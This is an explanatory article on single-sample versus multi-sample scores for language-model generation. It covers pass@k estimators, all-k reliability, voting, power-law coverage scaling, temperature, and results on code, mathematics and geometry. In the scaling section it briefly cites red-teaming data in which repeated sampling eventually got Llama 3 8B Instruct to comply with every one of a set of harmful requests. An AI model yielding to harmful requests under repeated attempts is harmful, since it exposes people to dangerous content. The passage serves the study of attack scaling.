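# Single-sample and multi-sample scores in the evaluation of open-ended generation

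## What does a single-sample score measure?

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose one. Most decoding rules involve chance, so the same prompt can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. Benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems that researchers use to compare models, usually report one number, the average quality of a single output. Researchers also compute scores from several outputs per problem, and these can be much higher or lower than the single-output score for the same model.

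A *sample* is one complete output from a model for one prompt. A *run* is one pass of a system over a whole benchmark.

### From token probabilities to a success probability

The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so a model and a decoding rule together define a probability distribution over all possible outputs. The main control on that distribution is the temperature, $T$, which changes each token's probability $q$ to a number proportional to $q^{1/T}$. If the model gives one token 80% and the only other token 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 67% and 33%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives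 the same output every time. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that many systems also exclude unlikely tokens through top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold.

The success probability $p_i$ is the chance that one sample for problem $i$ is correct, given a fixed model, prompt format, decoding settings and a grader that marks each output right or wrong. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that the grader would accept.

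A model's chance of success varies widely from problem to problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex succeeded 90% of the time at adding one to every number in a list, 17% of the time at summing the odd numbers in a list's even positions, and 0.5% of the time at unscrambling a string. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) reports results from 32 samples of Llama-2 7B on each of 1,695 test cases at a temperature of 0.9. The model failed 266 cases every time, passed 224 every time, and had mixed results on the other 1,205.

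The single-sample score, usually written pass@1, is the mean of these probabilities over the benchmark's $M$ problems:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

The "1" in pass@1 means that the quantity is the expected score of one sample, but researchers can draw any number of samples to estimate it. One run with one sample per problem gives a rough estimate. Avg@N, the average score of N samples per problem, estimates the same quantity more precisely. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drew 64 samples per question, and *Light-R1* (2025) supports this choice, reporting that with 16 samples or fewer, the score of one unchanged model moved by more than 3 points between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting pass@1 from a single run and notes that few state how many runs they used.

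A greedy score is a different quantity, though papers sometimes give it the same label. It depends on one particular output per problem, which is either right or wrong regardless of $p_i$. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved 67.7% of a set of programming problems with greedy decoding, against an average of 48.2% over 128 samples at a temperature of 1. They also found a school mathematics question that the same model answered correctly with greedy decoding but incorrectly in 89% of its samples.

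Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most of their benchmarks, but a temperature of 1 with no cut-off is a harsh setting for small models. The result also does not hold for models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. Every reasoning model in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) at least sometimes fell into repetitive loops under greedy decoding. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports gaps of 12 to 18 points between greedy and sampled scores for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and attributes them to the same kind of loop.

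### Scores that use several samples

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If samples are independent and each solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, all k fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so coverage is the mean of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over the problems. Estimating it from a finite batch of samples requires a small correction. Coverage is the right score for someone who can easily recognise a correct output, such as a programmer with a thorough test suite or a mathematician with a proof checker.

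A company answering customers has the opposite concern, because each customer gets one conversation and every conversation needs to go well. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, therefore introduced all-k reliability, or pass^k, which is the share of problems for which all k samples are correct. Its expected value is the mean of $p_i^k$. In the paper, a GPT-4o agent completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the agent must have been close to certain to succeed on some tasks and unreliable on others, a difference that the single-attempt score does not measure.

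A system can often generate several samples but has to return only one. It then needs a selector, which is any rule that picks one output without seeing the answer key. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a majority vote, which extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most frequent one. Its score measures the performance a user can expect from asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a second model trained to grade outputs, and the resulting score measures the performance of the model and the scorer together.

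Oracle selection uses the answer key or reference text to pick the best sample. It can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown, but its score is the highest any selector could achieve on those samples. With right-or-wrong grading, this score equals coverage, as Chen and colleagues point out. The headroom is the oracle score minus the single-sample score.

### Four problems, five scores

A hypothetical benchmark has four problems, A to D, with success probabilities of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. On problem C, 20% of samples are correct, 50% give the same wrong answer, and 30% give various other wrong answers.

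| Problem | One sample correct | At least one of ten correct | Vote over very many samples | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | right | 100% |
| B | 60% | 99.99% | right | 0.6% |
| C | 20% | 89% | wrong | about 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | wrong | 0% |
| **Benchmark** | **45%** | **72%** | **50%** | **25%** |

The fifth score, oracle selection from ten samples, is again 72%, which leaves 27 points of headroom over the average single-run score of 45%. No single run can score 45%, because with four problems every score is a multiple of 25%. A run scores 25% with probability 0.32, 50% with probability 0.56 and 75% with probability 0.12, which gives the 45% average.

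Voting helps on problem B and hurts on problem C. On B, the correct answer is also the most common, so voting over many samples raises the chance of returning it from 60% to nearly 100%. On C, a single sample is correct 20% of the time, but one wrong answer appears 50% of the time, so each extra sample makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes pass@k as approaching 100% by ten attempts while pass^k falls to 0%. This applies to a single task whose success probability is well away from both 0% and 100%. On the benchmark above, coverage cannot exceed 75%, because the model never solves D, and all-k reliability cannot fall below 25%, because it always solves A. The number of such problems cannot be determined from the single-sample score. A model with a 45% chance on each of the four problems would have the same single-sample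 score, but a coverage of 99.7% at ten samples and an all-ten reliability of 0.03%.

Current models show both patterns. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) drew six samples per question from 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Of two OpenAI models, the small GPT-6 Luna had a single-sample score of 74.8%, a coverage of 85.4% at four samples and an all-four reliability of 60.9%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the three figures were 97.8%, 97.9% and 97.5%. Drawing more samples from Astra gains almost nothing here, because most of its failures are on questions it fails every time.

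### The benchmarks and their graders

A success probability is always the probability of satisfying a particular grader. In HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, the grader is a set of unit tests. Each of the 164 Python problems gives a function's name and inputs with a short description, and the model has to write the rest. An average of 7.7 tests per problem then run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Chen and colleagues chose tests over comparison with a reference solution because countless different programs do the same job, and they found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct programs did. Tests can also miss errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that single-sample scores fell by up to 19.3% on a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests.

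MATH-500 has 500 mathematics questions on topics including algebra, geometry, number theory and probability. The model may reason at any length but must finish with a short answer, which a program compares with an answer key.

CNN/DailyMail and XSum test summarisation. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with summaries a few sentences long, and XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Researchers usually score both with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words a summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

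If the reference is "the council closed the old bridge", the summary "the city shut the old bridge" matches four of its six words and two of its five word pairs, for a ROUGE-1 of 67% and a ROUGE-2 of 40%. "The council opened the old bridge" scores 83% and 60%, though it means the opposite. ROUGE takes little compute and is repeatable, and across many articles it indicates whether summaries cover the same content as the references, but a higher score on one article does not establish that the summary is better. Typical scores are also low. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) reports an average ROUGE-1 of about 33 out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CNN/DailyMail.

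ROUGE scores summaries on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong, so the expected score replaces the success probability. The single-sample score is then the expected ROUGE of one sample, and oracle selection picks the sample with the highest ROUGE out of N. Coverage and all-k reliability also need a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents graded scores, sets the mark at 0.75. It measures coverage by counting the tasks on which the best attempt reaches that mark, and all-k reliability by counting those on which the worst attempt does.

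### Why open-ended output is hard to vote on or check

In a multiple-choice test, thousands of samples give at most four or five different answers, which are easy to count and to check against a key. Short mathematical answers are nearly as easy to count and check once a program has extracted them and recognised that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. Wang and colleagues say that their voting method works only where the final answer comes from a fixed set.

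Two good summaries of one article will almost never match word for word, so counting exact matches gives each sample one vote and no basis for choosing among them. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) lists summarisation, creative writing and open-ended question answering as tasks with this problem. Programs also differ in their text, but running them can show which ones behave alike. Any vote over free text needs a measure of similarity to decide which samples agree, and a poor measure can count one idea as several different answers or group a true statement with its opposite.

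The same freedom makes outputs hard to check. Code has tests, even if they are incomplete, but a summary has no equivalent, and in deployment there is no reference text to compare it with. Human readers are slow and costly, and Anthropic notes that model graders give varying verdicts and need to be calibrated against people.

### In what sense the score "understates"

*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, argues that conventional scores reflect average-case behaviour and can underestimate a model's true capability, because further samples might have contained a correct solution. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes pass@1 as reflecting what a user would experience from a single query. The two statements are compatible, because a single-sample score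 correctly measures one draw but is a low estimate of what a system can return if it draws several samples and selects well.

When a system draws k samples and returns one, its score depends on the selector, the method that chooses which sample to return. Any selector succeeds when all k samples are correct and fails when none is, so its expected score lies between all-k reliability and coverage. Picking a sample at random gives the single-sample score in expectation. A selector scores higher only if it picks correct samples more often than random choice does, and lower if it picks them less often. With ten samples in the four-problem example, the worst possible selector scores 25%, a random one 45% and a perfect one 72%. On a benchmark made up entirely of problems like C, a majority vote over many samples would score close to zero, so the single-sample score of 20% would overstate that system's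 accuracy.

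## How does the chance of a correct output grow with more samples?

Coverage is the highest score that any selector can reach, so the value of extra samples depends on how quickly coverage grows. On a single problem, coverage climbs fast and levels off near 100%. On a whole benchmark, it usually climbs much more slowly, because most of the problems still unsolved after the first few samples are hard.

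### From one problem to a benchmark

For a problem with success probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Codex solved the three programming problems in the previous section 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. With ten samples, it would find at least one correct program almost 100%, 84% and 5% of the time. When the chance $p$ that a single sample is correct is small, about $0.7/p$ samples give an even chance of at least one success, or about 140 samples for the third problem.

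The formula requires that samples do not influence each other. Ordinary repeated sampling meets this condition, since each sample starts again from the same prompt. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), Bay and Yearick looked for drift across five sessions, each with 256 samples per MATH-500 problem. The success rate on each problem varied between sessions little more than chance would produce. The formula does not apply to an agent that reads the error message from one attempt before making the next.

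Coverage on a benchmark is the average of these curves over its problems. Putting the benchmark's single-sample score into the one-problem formula overestimates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty. The three Codex rates average 36%, so the formula gives 99% coverage at ten samples, but the true average of the three curves is 63%. Ten samples on the easiest problem yield about nine correct programs, but coverage counts the problem only once.

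The general reason is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, whose graph curves upward, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average. The miss rate $(1-p)^k$, the chance that all $k$ samples fail, is convex in $p$ for $k \geq 2$, so the average miss rate is at least $(1-\bar{p})^k$, where $\bar{p}$ is the mean success rate. The two are equal only if every problem has the same success rate. At $k=2$ the gap is exactly the variance of the success rates. Bay and Yearick measured this variance for Llama 3 8B on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. The model's single-sample score was 27%, and their figures imply that a second sample raises coverage to about 37%, compared with the 47% given by the shortcut $1-(1-\bar{p})^2$.

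### Estimating coverage from a batch of samples

Researchers don't know $p$ exactly, so they estimate coverage from a finite batch of samples. The simplest method is to draw exactly $k$ samples per problem and record whether any of them is correct, but this gives only a noisy yes or no for each problem. Chen and colleagues drew a larger batch of $n = 200$ samples per problem and counted the number $c$ that were correct. They then calculated the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples from the batch that contain at least one correct sample.

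There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Each group of $k$ is a set of $k$ independent samples, so it contains only failures with probability $(1-p)^k$. Averaging over groups doesn't change that expected value, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true coverage.

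With $n=10$, $c=3$ and $k=5$, there are 252 possible groups of five samples, of which 21 contain only failures. The estimate is therefore $1-21/252$, or 0.917. Plugging the observed success rate of 30% into the one-problem formula gives $1-0.7^5$, or 0.832. This is lower because the formula is equivalent to drawing five samples from the batch with replacement, which can select the same failure more than once.

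If the true success rate is 30%, the true coverage is 0.832, and the plug-in formula is more accurate than the unbiased estimator on this batch. But other batches would contain one, two or five correct samples. Averaged over all possible counts, the plug-in formula gives 0.760 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.832. Jensen's inequality explains this error too, because the observed success rate varies around the true one, which raises the average estimated miss rate. Applying the plug-in formula to each problem's observed rate therefore understates coverage on average, while applying it to the benchmark's true mean rate overstates coverage.

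Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in bias persists even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. It also shrinks as $n$ grows, so a team that draws more samples can report higher coverage for an identical model. The unbiased estimator removes this advantage, though it still has sampling error and requires at least $k$ samples per problem. Its binomial coefficients get very large, so software usually computes the ratio as a product of $c$ terms:

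$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

In the example, this is $\frac{3}{8}\times\frac{4}{9}\times\frac{5}{10}=\frac{1}{12}$, the same as 21/252.

The $n$ in the formula must be the number of independent attempts at the whole problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) identifies a misuse in which $n$ is the number of unit tests for a single program and $c$ is the number it passes. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Both programs are wrong, and each is only one attempt. The tests all run on the same code, so they don't measure how another sample would perform.

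Jiang and colleagues describe this as a fault in current benchmarks, but the faulty code they show comes from their own framework, CodeBench, and most of their data are synthetic. They show that the mistake inflates scores, but not how common it is. A small trial with real software shows how much the share of tests passed can exceed the share of attempts that succeed. A coding agent made one attempt at each of five repair tasks and passed an average of 80% of the tests per task, but completed only one task. In one failed attempt, its change passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but neither of the two tests for the requested fix.

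### Rankings can reverse as k grows

Because coverage is an average of curves, a model with a higher single-sample score can fall behind when both models get more attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three problems. Model 1 has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and model 2 has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25.

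| Samples per problem | Coverage, model 1 | Coverage, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 66.8% | 46.6% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 83.9% |
| 100 | 69.8% | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 95.5% | 100.0% |

Model 1 almost always solves two of the three problems within five samples, but its score then barely rises, because the third problem needs about 700 samples for a 50% chance of being solved. Model 2 is worse on two of the problems but has a reasonable chance on all three, so it overtakes Model 1 at the eleventh sample. Neither model is better at every $k$, so anyone comparing them has to specify how many attempts the user can make.

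The same paper reports such reversals between real models. Instruct models, which have extra training to follow instructions, usually scored higher than their base models with one sample. With enough samples, the base model matched or overtook the instruct model in all three pairs tested on two easier programming benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of competition problems, this happened in only one pair. Among four chat models on LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 ranked first with one sample, by only 0.1 points, and last with 200.

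### Why benchmark coverage often follows a power law

On a single problem, the miss rate falls exponentially, since each further sample multiplies it by $1-p$. Across a whole benchmark, it typically falls more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that coverage kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples, often in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of $k$. They modelled coverage with an exponentiated power law, $e^{-ak^{-b}}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is high, the miss rate under this law is close to $ak^{-b}$, so multiplying $k$ by a fixed factor divides the miss rate by a roughly fixed factor.

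Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how exponential curves could average to a power law. They first confirmed that the individual curves are exponential, using records of repeated attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and to make chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. The average can still follow a power law because the problems vary in difficulty. After $k$ samples, the model has probably solved the problems with success rates well above $1/k$ but not those with rates well below it, so the miss rate at $k$ is roughly the share of problems with success rates below $1/k$. That share shrinks slowly as $k$ grows if the benchmark has enough very hard problems.

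The Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, makes this exact. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, and a smaller $\alpha$ puts more problems near a success rate of zero. Multiplying the density by the miss rate $(1-p)^k$ only changes the second exponent, so the average miss rate is a ratio of two standard integrals:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

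Here $B$ is the beta function and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The approximation holds for large $k$. The simplest case is $\alpha=\beta=1$, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The miss rate is then exactly $1/(k+1)$, which is 50% after one sample, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If every problem instead had a success rate of 50%, ten samples would reduce the miss rate to about 0.1%.

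Halving an exponential miss rate takes a fixed number of extra samples, but Bay and Yearick point out that halving a power-law miss rate takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many samples. That factor is 2 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 16 when $\alpha$ is 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent $b$ appears if the density of success rates near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$ and, under mild conditions, only then. The success rates therefore don't have to follow a Beta distribution. The theory also explains why coverage rose faster than a power law for attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct. These attacks succeeded on every harmful request within the sampling budget, so there was no group of extremely hard cases.

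A power law can't continue forever on a finite benchmark. If the model has some chance of solving every problem, the hardest one eventually accounts for most of the misses, and the miss rate falls exponentially. If the model can never solve some problems, the miss rate levels off at their share of the benchmark. A good fit over the measured range therefore doesn't show how coverage behaves far beyond it.

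### Predicting coverage at large k

Measuring coverage directly at 10,000 samples per problem on a benchmark of 128 problems takes at least 1.28 million samples. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict coverage from far fewer samples.

They criticise a common method that fits a straight line to the logarithm of coverage against the logarithm of $k$ and extrapolates from it. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The behaviour at small $k$ may also differ from the long-run trend. The line also has no upper limit. If coverage is 20% at one sample and 40% at ten, the line predicts 80% at 100 and an impossible 160% at 1,000. The exponentiated power law of Brown and colleagues does not have this last fault, because it stays below 100% whenever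 its constants are positive.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of difficulty across problems. They assume that each problem's success rate comes from a Beta distribution and that its number of correct samples follows a binomial distribution. They choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely, then compute coverage at any $k$ from the fitted distribution. A problem with no successes in 50 samples is evidence of a low success rate, but it doesn't force the estimate to zero.

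They also allocate the sampling budget unevenly. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Coverage at 1,000 samples depends heavily on whether a problem's success rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, but not on whether it is 25% or 75%, because the model will solve the problem at either of those higher rates.

They tested their predictions on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem on programming, mathematics and harmful requests. With a total of 10,000 samples, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, their predictions were closer to the measured coverage than those of the straight-line method or of an earlier distribution-fitting method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which underestimated coverage at large $k$.

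A simulation suggests that most of the gain comes from the better fit. With 64 problems and 256 samples in total, the typical error in predicted coverage at 1,000 samples was about 17 percentage points for the earlier method and 0.4 for the new one. Sampling the hard problems more reduced the new method's error to 0.2. But the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution and so favours the new method.

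Real benchmarks may not fit a Beta distribution well. A Beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so the fitted curve always approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark on which half the problems were impossible. When samples were spread evenly across problems, their method overestimated coverage because it could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones. Sampling the hard problems more reduced the error. Their real data also can't resolve success rates below about 1 in 10,000, so predictions for millions of samples remain untested.

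### Temperature and diversity

The success rates depend on the temperature. Chen and colleagues found that a 679-million-parameter version of Codex had its best single-sample score at a temperature of 0.2 and its best 100-sample coverage at 0.8.

A made-up benchmark of two problems shows why. On each problem, the model has six possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, one has a probability of 50% and the other five have 10% each. The correct output is the most likely one on problem X and one of the other five on problem Y. The table treats each output as a single token so that the temperature rule from the previous section applies directly.

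| Temperature | Success rate on X | Success rate on Y | Coverage, 1 sample | Coverage, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 3% | 43% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 83% |
| 2 | 31% | 14% | 22% | 87% |
| Very high | 17% | 17% | 17% | 84% |

With one sample, the best choice is always to return the most likely output, which solves X but never solves Y. With ten samples, X is nearly certain to be solved even at a temperature of 1, so a lower success rate on X is acceptable if it raises the chance of solving Y. At very high temperatures, all six outputs are equally likely, and the loss on X outweighs the gain on Y.

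For a single problem, the best temperature is the same for every $k$, because the temperature that maximises $p$ also maximises $1-(1-p)^k$. The best temperature for a whole benchmark rises with $k$, because the easy problems reach full coverage first and the remaining gains come from problems on which the model's most likely output is wrong. This rise has a limit, since outputs contain many tokens and too much randomness at each one eventually ruins the text. When Wang, Cassano and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2, coverage improved at higher temperatures but seemed to level off towards the top of the range. Two models can also have different best temperatures at the same $k$, so comparing them at one shared temperature may favour one of them.

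For independent samples, coverage depends only on the model's success rate on each problem. Raising the temperature is often said to help because it makes samples more diverse, but greater diversity improves coverage at large $k$ only if it raises the success rates on hard problems.

The kind of diversity also matters. Wang, Cassano and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five solution ideas for each of 75 programming problems and then 25 programs from each idea. The programs from a given idea tended to be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. More samples therefore help little if they only rename variables or rearrange lines, but trying another idea can solve a problem that earlier samples did not.

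PlanSearch has the model write several observations about a problem, combine them into different plans, and turn each plan into a program. With 200 samples, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coverage on LiveCodeBench from 55.6% to 77.0%, but it often lowered the single-sample score. Each program also took about six times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling, so PlanSearch did better only at budgets of around 10,000 tokens per problem or more. Its programs are not fully independent because they share observations, so the usual formula is only an approximation.

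Across models and methods, the paper also found a strong correlation between the diversity of ideas, as judged by a language model, and the relative gain from one sample to 200. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because a method that lowers the single-sample score will show a larger relative gain even if its coverage at 200 samples stays the same.

Training experiments give more direct evidence because they change diversity deliberately. In *Beyond Pass@k* (not the paper on unit tests with the same short title), Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open models to write programs, rewarding outputs that passed the tests. They measured how similar the programs were with JPlag, a code plagiarism detector. Rewarding correctness alone made the sampled programs more alike on 57% of prompts and less alike on 36%. Average coverage was still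 higher than the original models', by 11.5 points at ten samples and 10.6 at 100.

Adding a penalty for near-duplicate programs increased those gains to 19.7 and 17.3 points. The average single-sample score also rose more, by 16.4 points instead of 9.5, so greater diversity does not always lower that score. With the penalty, though, the single-sample score fell on 29% of prompts, compared with 14% without it, while coverage at 100 samples fell on only 2%.

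## How large is the gap on code and mathematics?

Code was the first domain where researchers measured a large gap between single-sample and multi-sample scores. The models they used are now several generations old, but the results show how much of that gap a few tests can recover.

### Codex and AlphaCode, 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and reached a coverage of 72.3% with 100. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions, reached 77.5% with 100 samples. When they chose the Codex-S sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the benchmark's tests, the score was 44.5%. A single Codex-S sample at the same temperature scored 32.2%, so this method closed about a quarter of the gap to 77.5%.

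Filtering with tests recovered far more of the headroom. Problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest tasks, come with three examples of an input and its correct output, which every contestant can see. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and scored the rest. On introductory problems, a program that passed the examples was correct 22.8% of the time, against 4.1% for an unfiltered one. Coverage was 25.0%, so filtering recovered 89% of the headroom. It recovered an even larger share on the hardest problems, but coverage there was only 3.2%.

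DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, used the same idea on a much larger scale (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). It wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted only ten. It first discarded programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. A second model then wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

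With a million samples, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the validation problems. On a separate test set, its score rose from 16.4% with 1,000 samples to 29.6% with 100,000. A problem counted as solved if any of ten submissions chosen from the samples passed the hidden tests, so these scores allow more than one attempt but far fewer than coverage does. When Li and colleagues picked the ten submissions at random, drawing more samples did not raise the score. Filtering and grouping the samples made the extra ones useful, but the score still fell well short of the whole pool's coverage.

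### Who holds the check

Brown and colleagues tested code, formal proofs and ordinary mathematics in one 2024 study. Their hardest coding benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, where one sample is an agent's complete attempt to edit the project. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, it resolved 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time.

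The 56% overstates what most users can achieve. Brown and colleagues treat it as achievable because unit tests can identify a working attempt, but the benchmark's tests include ones that developers wrote alongside the real fix, and someone with a new bug doesn't have those yet. Such a user can reject attempts that break existing tests or fail to remove the reported error, but may still have several candidates left. The benchmark's tests were also inconsistent on the same code for 11.3% of the issues, though leaving those issues out hardly changed the result.

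Wang, Cassano and colleagues found a smaller gap on LiveCodeBench in the same year. The best single-sample score among their models was 41.4%, and the best coverage from 200 ordinary samples was 60.6%, though the two figures may come from different models.

Formal proofs are the clearest case because the user can run the same proof checker as the evaluator, so a system could deliver any proof that counts towards coverage. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of a set of 130 Lean problems than GPT-4o did with one attempt per problem.

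Most mathematics benchmarks ask for a final answer, which a user has no checker to verify. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, re-analysed Brown and colleagues' samples on 128 MATH problems and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 27% with one sample. With 10,000 samples per problem, at least one was correct on 126 of the 128 problems (98.4% coverage), but majority voting stayed near 43%, or about 55 problems.

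Iyengar splits the success of such a system into two factors, the chance that the pool contains a correct sample (coverage) and the chance that the selector picks one when it does. Here the first factor is 98% and the second only about 44%. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose by more than 15 points. Brown and colleagues tried selecting by a vote, a reward model and a combination of the two, and the method that improved most over that range went from 40.5% to 41.4%. On most of the problems added to coverage in that range, the model is right less than 1% of the time. A correct answer that rare almost never wins a vote, and a reward model has to find it among thousands of wrong ones.

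This difference between code and mathematics arises because users are more likely to have tests than answer keys. A test specifies what a program should do with a given input, and a programmer can often write one without knowing how to write the program. The evaluator has the key to a mathematics problem, but the key is the answer itself, so a user who had it wouldn't need the model.

The division isn't strict, since anyone can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it, and plenty of code has no tests. Li (2026), in *Can Repeated Sampling Help Smaller Language Models Outperform Larger Models*, sampled completions for single lines of code inside larger projects, where a test for the missing line rarely exists. Li measured quality by similarity to the line the developer wrote, and found that choosing by log-probability left better completions unused.

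Selection in mathematics can also do much better than it did for Llama. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three scores for its first reasoning model, o1, on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The model averaged 74% with one sample, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked one of 1,000. OpenAI published no coverage figure, but coverage can't exceed 100%, so the scoring function must have recovered at least 70% of the headroom.

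The same announcement includes a result on code. A version of o1 with further training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions on each of six problems. Submitting 50 samples at random would have scored 156 points on average. Choosing the 50 with public tests, model-written tests and a learned scorer gave 213 points, and raising the limit to 10,000 submissions gave 362, enough for a gold medal. Selection therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap between random submission and the 10,000-submission score.

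### Formal geometry in 2026

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, examined where coverage is lost. They chose 441 hard problems, including 406 that a specialised geometry solver had failed to solve. From each problem and a written list of its given facts, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model generated 16 derivations at a temperature of 0.8, each ending in a number. Yue and Qu compared selectors on the same 16 derivations per problem, so any difference between the scores comes from selection alone.

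Two of the selectors used a verifier, a second model trained on 31,701 labelled derivations to estimate the probability that a final answer is correct. Best-of-16 returns the answer with the highest estimate. The weighted vote raises each estimate to a fixed power, adds up the results for samples that share an answer, and returns the answer with the largest total.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One sample, on average | 24.17% |
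| Majority vote | 33.56% |
| Best-of-16 with the verifier | 36.51% |
| Weighted vote with the verifier | 37.99% |
| Coverage | 68.93% |

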